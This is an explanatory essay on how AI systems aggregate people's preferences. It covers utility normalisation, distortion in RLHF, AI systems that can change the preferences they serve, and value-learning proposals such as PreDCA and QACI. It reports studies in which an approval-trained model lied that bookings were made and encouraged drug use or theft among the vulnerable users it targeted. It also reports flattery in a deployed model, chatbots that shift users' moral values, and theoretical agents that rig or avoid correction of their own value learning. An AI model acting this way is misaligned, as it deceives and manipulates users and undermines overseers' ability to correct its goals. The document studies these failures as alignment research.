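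The weights also depend on whose powers we measure. Suppose the AI measures each person's range from the worst to the best outcome they could bring about by themselves. If Ann and Bob have identical preferences but Ann can change her life five times as much, her range is five times as wide and each of her gains counts a fifth as much. People would then have a reason to be or appear helpless. Using the AI's powers instead removes this incentive but can change the weights drastically. Controlling the whole universe might be 8 billion times as good as controlling an equal share of it for someone who wants as many resources as possible, but only twice as good for someone who soon has enough. Moving from the smaller range to the larger one would cut the first person's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 4 billion.

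One could avoid extremes by using something ordinary as the unit. A reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed counting one dollar, or a small slice of everything a person owns, as one unit of utility for everyone, since most decisions concern small changes. But the same reader noticed that if the AI spends less on someone, an extra dollar becomes worth more to them. To bring that dollar back to one unit, the AI has to shrink all their utilities, so it spends even less on them next time, and in the limit they get nothing.

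### Adding useless options

Equal variance and mean-max both depend on an average over the options, so someone has to decide which options to include. Suppose we add a copy of the fifth option, which is worth 0 to both Ann and Bob. Under equal variance, option 1 now beats option 2 by 2.96 to 2.78, so Ann wins because of an added option that nobody wants. Under mean-max, the same result takes eight copies.

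Adding copies of existing options doesn't affect equal range, but adding a new best or worst option for someone can change the result. Under equal range, Ann's favourite, option 1, beats option 2 by 1.1 to 1.0. If Bob can add an option that is as far below 0 for Ann as option 1 is above it, her range doubles and option 1 falls to 0.6, while option 2 stays at 1.0.

Under equal variance, a distinction nobody cares about can change how much a person's utilities count. Suppose Ann cares only about what the AI does if it rains tomorrow and Bob only about what it does if it stays dry, and the two are equally likely. If it rains, the AI will also learn whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. Nobody cares about the star, but the AI can now make separate plans for the two kinds of rainy day. A random plan now includes two independent choices for rain, and their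 effects on Ann's expected utility partly average out. Her standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so equal variance scales her utilities up by 41%. Armstrong considered this a big worry, because it means we can't ignore facts that everyone agrees are irrelevant.

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong tried replacing the random option in mean-max with the favourite of a randomly chosen person, the "random dictator". Copies of an option then make no difference, and options that nobody would choose drop out. But this version counts popularity twice. If nine people want one thing and a tenth wants another, a random dictator gives each of the nine an expected utility of 0.9 and the tenth only 0.1. The method divides each person's utility by what they still have to gain, which multiplies the utilities of the nine by 10 and that of the tenth by about 1.1. The majority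 then outweighs the minority by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. One of Armstrong's readers also noticed that people could cheat by declaring a favourite that is terrible for their opponents. The opponents would then have more to gain over the random dictator, so the method would scale down their utilities.

One way to try to limit all these effects is to normalise again for each decision, using only the options at hand. MacAskill and colleagues prove that any such method can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. When there are only two options, every such method gives each person's favourite the same fixed advantage over the other, so the sum becomes a majority vote, and the three passengers who couldn't agree on a route have the same problem as before. Normalising this way also prevents people from expressing that one decision matters more to them than another. MacAskill and colleagues would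 rather set the scale once, across every decision that might arise, with each decision weighted by its prior probability. They admit that this is much harder to apply and defend it as a standard of what is right, not as a procedure. An AI that used it would need a list of possible decisions and their probabilities, and could change everyone's weight by revising the list.

### The scale inside RLHF

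Developers who train language models with RLHF usually don't ask raters for utilities, so they have nothing to normalise. They still end up with a scale. The standard method assumes that a rater chooses answer *x* over answer *y* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))),

where *u* is the rater's utility function and *β* measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. This is the Bradley–Terry model. The method then fits a single reward function to everybody's choices, as if they all came from one person.

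Choices between two answers give some information about intensity, because people choose more reliably when they care more. With *β* = 5, someone who prefers an answer by 0.1 picks it 62% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 1 picks it 99.3% of the time. The second preference is ten times as strong but moves the rate only four times as far from 50%. Beyond that point a stronger preference has almost no effect, because the rate can't exceed 100%. This scale measures strength by consistency, so if Ann reads carefully and Bob clicks at random half the time, her preferences look stronger than his.

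Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree and the training data doesn't show who made each choice, the learned rewards rank answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, so the ranking depends on how often raters prefer an answer, not how strongly.

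If Ann and Bob each compare every pair of their five options, always pick the one they prefer and split ties evenly, option 1 wins 5 of its 8 comparisons and option 2 wins 5.5. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer therefore picks option 2. Ann can change the model's choice with the kind of misreporting that Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about. If she ranks option 2 last, its wins fall to 4.

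Siththaranjan and colleagues use a chatbot that advises students on college admissions to illustrate how RLHF can lose information about the strength of people's preferences. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the few who need the money. As a partial remedy, the researchers estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. This shows where raters are likely to disagree, but the developer still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

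Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best average utility a model could have achieved, divided by what it does achieve, in the worst case. Suppose one student in five values an answer about the grant at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the grant answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With *β* = 5, the grant answer wins 50% of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The data look like coin tosses, yet the grant answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others only 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

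(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)),

which is about 2.5 when *β* is 5. More raters don't help, because the information isn't in their answers.

RLHF does worse than this limit. If training can move the model any distance from its starting point, the distortion is at most the square of the limit, about 6.4 here. In practice developers keep the model close to its starting point, and then the worst case grows exponentially with *β*. The proof uses three answers. Almost everyone loves the first, which appears in nearly all the comparisons. Most people mildly like the second, and a tiny minority loves the third. Both usually lose to the first, but the third loses slightly less often because its few fans always pick it, so it gets a higher reward than the second. This does harm when the starting model almost never produces the first answer, because training can then only shift the model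 between the other two, and the rewards shift it toward the third, which hardly anybody wants.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture the model is allowed to produce. This avoids the mistake with the three answers, but it still can't detect that the students who need the grant care ten times as much.

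These are worst cases, and they assume everyone has the same *β* and utilities between 0 and 1. The second assumption already limits how much one person can count. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, drop that limit and prove that with only two raters and two answers, no method can reliably recover the average of their rewards, even from unlimited data. Enormously different averages can produce almost identical choices, because a rater whose reward for one answer is 20 higher than for the other picks it practically every time, and so does a rater for whom the gap is 1,000.

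### Duplicate answers

A method based on Borda counts also depends on which options people compare. Suppose Ann and Bob's list gains two copies of option 5. Both prefer option 1 to each copy, while Ann is indifferent between the copies and option 2. Option 1 now has 9 wins and option 2 has 8.5, so the winner changes even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Real training data contain many near-copies because language models often write the answers that raters compare, and two answers may differ by a single synonym. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies can substantially change the rewards that standard RLHF learns. They propose giving an answer less weight the more it resembles others in the data, and they prove that near-copies then make little difference. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models in place of human raters, near-copies affected the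 standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

Discounting answers is easier to defend than discounting Dr. Evil's copies, because an answer can't be wronged by being counted for less. But discounting answers doesn't address duplicate raters, so a company could still gain influence over a model by submitting more judgments instead of more answers.

### Separate answers for separate groups

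A developer who knows something about each user doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that takes account of each user's groups, which may overlap. They prove that it can match the best possible guarantee within every group at once, and do much better in groups whose members share a favourite answer. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, the best single choice was on average 1.08 times as good as the new method's result and 1.28 times as good as Nash learning's.

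This would help with the Pell Grant if the chatbot can tell who has a low income. The developer has to name the groups in advance, and any group they miss gets no guarantee of its own. The approach also can't settle disputes over something people share. Ann and Bob can drink different coffees, but when the car drives Ann past Bob's house, its speed affects them both.

Developers can also ask the public directly. In 2025 OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from various countries rank possible answers to contested questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. The rankings didn't show how strongly people preferred one answer to another. OpenAI used them to find where people disagreed with the document, then drew up possible changes and decided which to adopt, rather than using a formula to turn the rankings into rules for its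 models.

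## AI systems that change the preferences they serve (from 2015)

The AIs discussed so far only measure people's preferences. An AI that talks to people or chooses what they read can also change those preferences, and it has an incentive to do so if its reward depends on how satisfied people are.

Suppose the self-driving car's reward is the total satisfaction of Ann and Bob. Fast driving gives Ann 10 units and Bob none, while slow driving gives Bob 6 and Ann none, so the car drives fast and gets 10 units a trip. Now suppose it can also send messages to Bob's phone that teach him to enjoy the sound of fast cars as much as he used to enjoy quiet. The messages cause a one-off 30 units of annoyance, but fast driving then produces 16 units a trip, which makes up for the annoyance after five trips. Over 500 trips the total is 7,970 units instead of 5,000, although the traffic outside Bob's house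 is the same as before.

The car could also earn 16 units a trip by teaching Ann to enjoy slow driving. It will therefore change whichever of them is easier to persuade and drive the way the other one likes. The zero-one rule doesn't prevent this, because only one of them scores 1 while they disagree, but both score 1 once they want the same speed.

An AI that can change preferences also needs more information than one that can't. When Ann's and Bob's preferences were fixed, adding a constant to either person's utilities made no difference to the car's choice. Now suppose the messages only make Bob indifferent between the two speeds. His new utilities could be 6 and 6, or 0 and 0, and he would make the same choices either way. Changing him raises the total only if they are 6 and 6. The car therefore needs a common zero point for the old Bob and the new one, as well as a common unit.

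### Avoiding an unwelcome answer

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, asked when an AI that learns its values from people would want to manipulate what it learns. In his example, taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an AI thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

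Suppose the AI already knows that people will say cake. If it asks, it will care only about cake and will bake one, for 1 unit. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly divided, so each death is worth half a unit to it and three deaths score 1.5. It therefore kills three people without asking. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer. When an AI can't predict the answer, it might try to influence it, for example by asking people when they are tired or by asking a leading question.

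To remove these incentives, Armstrong first requires the AI to judge its later actions by the values it will have at that time. He also requires that none of its actions shift its expected view of what is right. For every action *a* and every candidate set of values *u*,

E[P(*u* is right) after *a*] = P(*u* is right) now.

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. An AI that satisfies it can still learn. If it can't predict the programmers' answer, asking moves its probability for cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average stays at 0.5. If it knows they will say cake, it must already value only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

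The equation leaves a loophole. Suppose the AI can make three of one option but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. Without asking for advice, it makes three of the easier option, for an expected 1.5 units. If it asks, it expects a reliable source to say that the harder option is right. It would then make one of that, for 1 unit, so it prefers not to ask. The equation still holds, because cake is equally likely to be the easier or the harder option, and asking leaves the AI's probability that cake is right at 0.5 on average. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy to make, because an AI that can predictably shift its values given some fact may have a reason to manipulate its learning.

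Armstrong didn't know how to build an AI that meets this condition, so he also proposed a simpler design based on compensation. Whenever the AI switches from one utility function to another, it receives a constant that cancels the gain or loss it would expect from switching. It then has no reason to block the switch or to bring it about. But such an AI would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

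### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave these problems more general definitions. A learning process is riggable if the AI's choice of actions changes the reward function that it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if what the AI learns depends only on facts about the world that the AI can't affect, so that learning just means finding out those facts. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent advises:

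- If the parents agree, and the child doesn't know on what, asking either of them reveals something that was already true. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, so the child can't rig the result. But if the parents would give different answers, the choice of parent decides the career, so the child does influence it.
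- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the result by choosing whom to ask.

Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor gives 1, so a child who knows both answers in advance asks the mother, who will say "banker". The child still asks her if doing so reduces the reward by 1, since 9 is more than 1. But a banker and a doctor would both see that reduction as a loss with no benefit, so the child has chosen something worse by every standard it might adopt.

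Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the AI to waste reward in this way. They also prove that an uninfluenceable process is never riggable. A weaker form of the converse holds, in that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if we allow enough possible environments.

Preventing rigging is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, the chance that it will want white to win is one half, so this isn't rigging. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI reverses the rewards.

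The remedy is to make the AI learn from a counterfactual. An AI told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it there. It would gain nothing by doing this if we told it to maximise the reward function that would have been there had we never switched it on. Similarly, the car would gain nothing by messaging Bob if its reward depended on what he would have wanted without the messages. Another way to keep the AI from influencing the preferences it serves is to use the ones people had before it existed.

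Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid. An agent could visit either parent, collect money (worth 10 to a banker), or collect a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided them and took the money. Its expected reward was 4.9 because it still assigned some probability to banking being right, but by the doctor's standard it scored −0.1. The counterfactual agent, which went by what the mother would have said if asked, took the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

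That agent could work out what the mother would have said, but the car would have to estimate what Bob would have wanted. Preventing rigging also conflicts with another aim of AI safety, letting people correct an AI's goals while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process that allows this is almost certainly riggable.

### Before, during or after the change

People also change their minds for good reasons, and an AI that ignored every change would be a poor assistant. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman who tells her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order her some. If it refuses, it overrides what she wants now. But an assistant that maximised her future satisfaction might never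 have encouraged healthy eating, because soothing her worries about her health would have made her happier.

Carroll and colleagues model a person at time *t* as having a cognitive state *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action the AI takes can affect both the world and the person's next cognitive state. A person in state *θ* scores each step with a reward function *R*_*θ*, and the AI maximises the sum of the scores. To define that sum, the designer has to choose which *θ* to use for the scoring.

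For example, an AI can show a man conspiracy theories, which he would score at −100 now but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If he scores each step as he feels at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, it will always cause the change when it plans far enough ahead.

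They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences do the scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores the objections of everyone they were before |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can keep people as they were, or make them miserable later |
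| Natural shifts | Those they would have had if the AI did nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences; can still lead to influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, if these develop as they would have without the AI | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's at each step, planning only one step ahead | Allows quick manipulation and makes the AI less capable |
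| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set they could come to have must find the AI's plan at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time objective, because people click on what appeals to them at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the final objective, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when any flattery or omission has already influenced the rater.

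If the AI is scored by the man's initial preferences, it gets no credit for changing them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, it will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. The AI can even change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. By his initial preferences, the AI should talk him into poetry and keep him there, though each step would then score −10 by his new preferences. Scoring by natural shifts has the same flaw here, because without the AI he would have gone on longing to be a poet.

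A recommender that plans only one step ahead cannot carry out a long campaign of persuasion. It can still favor clickbait, however, because clickbait works in a single step and users only later stop trusting the recommendations. Planning further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, which is partly why YouTube explored it.

CEV is an example of the privileged objective, and its designer has to defend choosing extrapolated preferences. Unambiguous improvement avoids that choice by giving a veto to each of a person's possible selves, including the present one. The AI then can't convert the man, because his present self objects. But it may also be unable to help an addict recover, if one of his possible selves would rather stay addicted. A veto gives the most power to whoever is most content with inaction, as it did with the fanatics who could block any bargain that spared heretics.

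*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would allow an AI limited influence on a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences develop with the AI to how they would develop under a baseline, then caps both the total difference and how much the AI can add to it at each step. This would keep the car from transforming Bob in a week. But a good teacher and a propagandist may change someone's preferences by the same amount, and the caps would treat them alike. The designer also has to choose the baseline and a way to measure the distance between two sets of preferences.

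### Averaging over selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). When a decision will change you, or you will live with its results after you have changed, he thinks you should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of your past, present and future selves. No single self can dictate or veto the choice. The formula resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum, with one person's selves at different times in place of the members of society.

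It also has the same gap, because the weights are open. If the man's old self has weight *w* and his new self has the rest, showing him conspiracy theories has an average value of

−100*w* + 100(1 − *w*).

This is positive if *w* is below one half, so the AI converts him if it gives the new self more weight than the old one. Weighting each self by how long it lasts would let the AI create most of the support for its own decision. If it converts him on the first day of a 30-day month, the new self gets 29 of the 30 days. Dr. Evil did something similar when he created the voters who would outvote everyone else. Giving all the weight to the present self would stop this, but it would also let a teenager's AI ignore the adult who has to live with the results.

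The average assumes that the old self's 100 units and the new self's 100 units are on the same scale. Pivato thought that comparisons between similar minds are easiest, and a person is usually quite similar to who they were a year earlier. That similarity helps less if an AI has changed the person quickly and deeply, which is also when the comparison matters most.

### Training on users' approval

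These models show that an AI could gain by influencing people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to do so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The users wanted help with a personal problem, a booking, a risky decision or a political question.

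Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to do harmful things that earned good ratings. When the booking tool failed, it told users it had made the booking. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another version, only 2% of the users with personal problems would reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice.

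Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop this, even when they made up three quarters of it. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of the trip instead. The trained models often scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

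The model was small and had no real users. It learned to earn good ratings, which didn't always require changing what people wanted. The users who asked about drugs already wanted to take them, and the ones who asked for a booking were wrong about whether they had one.

A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. This is evidence of how training on approval changes a model, but not of whether users' preferences changed.

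### Changed opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success, moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

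Much of this advantage seems to come from how fast an AI can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

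Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

An opinion about a policy depends on what someone wants and on what they think the policy will do. If a chatbot convinces Bob that fast cars will soon be silent, he may stop supporting slow driving even though he wants quiet as much as ever. His utility function over outcomes is the same. The AI in these experiments worked by supplying claims, so it probably changed many beliefs. CEV could undo the effect of false ones. An AI that goes by people's stated opinions about policies would count the new opinion even if it rested on a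 false belief.

People could resist better if they knew when someone was trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they learn that it intends to. About 96% of that chatbot's claims passed the study's accuracy test, so the warning may have led people to discount some true claims as well as false ones.

### Changed judgments and values

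Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring changes in what people value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. One example was a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with one that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

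The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where the chatbot argued for leniency, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. The average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7 where it argued for strictness, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. People found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

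The results call for some caution because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. The neutral cases are a weak check on this because their average rating was already close to the middle, but Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule it out as the cause of the effect. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings wasn't statistically significant. The chatbot had no lasting overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

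Someone can also change their verdict on one manager without caring less about fairness. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) draws this distinction and measures general values rather than verdicts on particular cases. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

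All three chatbots still moved people towards personal values, such as achievement, and away from social ones. The shift was small to moderate, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations compared with reading the fixed text. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active while someone makes a particular judgment from their deeper priorities, which usually change over years. The conversation seems to have affected only the active values.

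Even a temporary shift matters if the AI measures people's values during or just after a conversation. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, so averaging over more people would not remove the shift, though it would largely cancel out random errors.

People may also come to prefer the AI itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. This is a change in preference rather than in a belief about policy, and it favours the system that caused it. But people made the choice immediately after the conversation, so the change might not last. To test longer use, the researchers worked with OpenAI on an experiment in which people talked to an AI every day for a month and were randomly assigned to personal topics, other topics or open-ended conversation.

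Random assignment lets researchers compare people who differ only in how they used the AI. An AI that infers people's preferences from everyday use usually can't make this comparison. If Bob stops minding fast cars after a year of talking to his assistant, his answers alone won't show whether he thought it over, got used to the noise or picked up the view from the assistant.

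## Reading people's values as they were before the AI existed (from 2022)

The AI wouldn't need to work out why Bob changed if it went by what he wanted before he had an assistant. In 2010, a reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested a similar way to stop Dr. Evil from outvoting humanity with copies of himself, which was to extrapolate the values of an earlier population, such as everyone alive in 2000. The AI would then use people's preferences as of a cut-off date and ignore all later changes.

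The same commenter objected that a cut-off in 2000 gives more weight to groups that grew much faster than others between 1900 and 2000. A cut-off in 1900 avoids this but favors the groups that grew fastest in the nineteenth century, and every earlier cut-off has the same problem. The commenter asked why Dr. Evil's gain in numbers should be less legitimate than the growth of these groups.

Another reader replied that Dr. Evil multiplied on purpose, and that societies eventually let even their ancestors' crimes lapse. That is a poor reason, since it rewards a massacre once people have forgotten the victims. A better reply is that the date is meant to stop people from manipulating the AI, and doesn't have to be fair to every group in history. Nobody in 1950 had children to influence a machine in 2045, when the story takes place. The years 1900 and 2000 work equally well for this purpose, so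 designers can choose between them on other grounds. A recent date includes more of the people who will live with the AI, and there is better evidence of what they wanted.

A reader called Alexandros proposed reading people's values as they were when someone first introduced the idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because nobody could have been trying to manipulate CEV before then. But Yudkowsky published the idea in 2004, so in 2045 nobody under about 40 would count. Using younger people's preferences as of 2004 wouldn't solve this, because someone born in 2010 had none then.

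### Finding the people who could have stopped the AI

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a method that reads people's values as they were before the AI existed. The AI forms hypotheses about the whole universe, including which programs the universe is running, rather than relying on what people tell it. It treats a person's mind as one of those programs. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, develops the theory behind this. Under that theory, roughly, a calculator is running the sum 7 × 8 if its display would have looked different had the answer been different.

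The method has five steps:

1. Under each hypothesis, the AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from coming into existence. Kosoy calls them precursors. They include the engineer who pressed the start button, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable.
2. It discards any hypothesis in which a precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI system.
3. It picks out the humans among the remaining precursors.
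4. It infers each human's utility function from the program that their mind was running before the AI started.
5. It combines these utility functions and acts on the result.

The first step can fail when a hypothesis already implies that the engineer starts the AI. Asking what would have happened if she hadn't then leads to a contradiction, so the AI could miss her, the most obvious precursor. Kosoy suggests also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open what she does.

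An AI that prefers simple explanations might conclude that its world is a simulation run by an alien intelligence. The alien would be a precursor, because it could have chosen not to run the simulation, and the AI might end up serving it. Kosoy's AI guards against this by discarding such hypotheses, apparently even if one of them is true.

To recognise humans, the AI would use a classifier based on a rough model of the human brain and a measure of how capable each agent is. Kosoy admits she has no concrete plan for a good enough classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. The classifier would also determine whose values count. Animals and earlier AI systems can be precursors, but she wants the AI to treat them as irrelevant.

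*PreDCA*, Tamsin Leake's summary of a talk by Kosoy, gives a formula for the fourth step. For each candidate utility function *U*, let *p* be the share of randomly chosen ways of behaving that would satisfy *U* at least as well as the person's own. Let *K*(*U*) be the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*. The AI then gives *U* the score

−log₂ *p* − *K*(*U*),

and each extra point makes *U* twice as probable.

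Suppose that over twenty evenings, Bob shuts his window on exactly those with traffic. Perhaps he wants quiet when cars pass and fresh air when they don't. Of the 2²⁰ possible patterns of opening and shutting the window, only his satisfies that wish fully, so the first term is 20. If the wish takes 8 bits to describe, this explanation scores 12. Or perhaps he simply wants to shut his window on those particular evenings. The first term is again 20, but listing the evenings takes about 20 bits, so this explanation scores about 0. The AI therefore considers the first explanation about 2¹², or 4,096, times as probable. Leake points out that without the penalty for length, a table would count as an agent that is extremely good at being exactly that table.

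### What the AI gains by changing people

In the earlier example, the car gained by sending Bob messages until he enjoyed the sound of fast cars, even though the messages subtracted 30 units for annoyance. Under PreDCA, the car uses Bob's utility function from before the car existed, so a fast trip is still worth 10 units however much he comes to enjoy it. Over 500 trips, the total would be 4,970 units with the messages and 5,000 without them, so the car doesn't send them.

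Killing Bob wouldn't help the car either. His utility function stays in the sum after his death, and since he presumably wanted to live, the total goes down. The car also can't gain by creating supporters, because an agent whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be one of its precursors. Armstrong would call this way of learning values uninfluenceable, since it depends only on facts the AI can't affect.

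The cut-off stops the AI from making its goal easier by changing what people want, but it doesn't forbid persuasion, and the AI may have other reasons to change people. If Bob protests by standing in the road, persuading him to stop makes it easier to drive fast. Ann may also have wanted everyone on the street to love fast cars, and the AI would then count that wish as a reason to convert Bob. If Bob had earlier wished not to be manipulated, that would count against this.

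### Kosoy's later versions and Leake's alternative

Kosoy first proposed combining the utility functions of all the human precursors. She noted that these might include every human who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids, since a distant ancestor could also have prevented the AI. Counting all of them would end the argument over 1900 and 2000, but the dead far outnumber the living, and most of them knew nothing of modern technology. She therefore suggested a way for the AI to identify its user, the precursor in closest contact with it.

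*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later overview of her research, renames the method Physicalist Superimitation and describes its aim as learning and acting on the user's values. She still calls the method hypothetical and says most of the work on her agenda remains to be done. Kosoy has continued to work on the underlying theory of learning in lectures from 2024 and later papers.

In Leake's summary, the user is the person as they were in the instant before the AI existed. The AI can predict what that person would do in new situations, but ignores how the real person later changes. Leake doubted, however, that the mathematics would pick out the part of someone's mind whose wishes we would want an AI to follow. Her alternative, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), uses one recorded day. Before doing anything else, the AI sends its user a file of random text. The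 user thinks for a day and sends back an answer. The AI then adopts a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else.

For example, the imaginary file might ask for a utility function that represents human values. The AI predicts the person's answer and puts it in a second imaginary file, with a request to improve it. This repeats until the person answers that the work is finished. A chain of 1,000 files gives nearly three years of thought by someone who restarts on the same morning each time. The AI can't influence that person, because the day is over before the AI begins to pursue any goal. Leake and Persson later wrote the plan out mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

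QACI lets a person reflect before committing the AI to anything, whereas PreDCA infers what they already want. But in QACI everything, including how the AI should weigh everyone else, depends on one person's state of mind on one day. Leake suggests sending questions to several people who can work together, or choosing at random among many recorded days. This would reduce the influence of anyone's bad mood, but not of a belief they all shared.

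### Propaganda before the cut-off

Suppose 100 people have to choose between X and Y, and 60 of them favour X. A developer announces an AI that will do what people want, and supporters of Y run a propaganda campaign that converts 18 of the 60. After the AI starts, it converts another 30 people.

| When the AI reads preferences | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| At the announcement | 60 | 40 |
| At switch-on | 42 | 58 |
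| After its own propaganda | 12 | 88 |

The AI chooses X if the cut-off is at the announcement, and Y if it is at switch-on. With either cut-off, the AI doesn't count the 30 people it converted later, so Kosoy is right that it wouldn't gain from its own propaganda. But with a cut-off at switch-on, it fully counts any values that other people's propaganda changed before then.

It can also make a temporary effect permanent. Most of the change in opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues measured later wore off. If the same happened here, most of the 18 converts might come to favour X again, while the AI kept serving Y because they wanted Y on the day it started.

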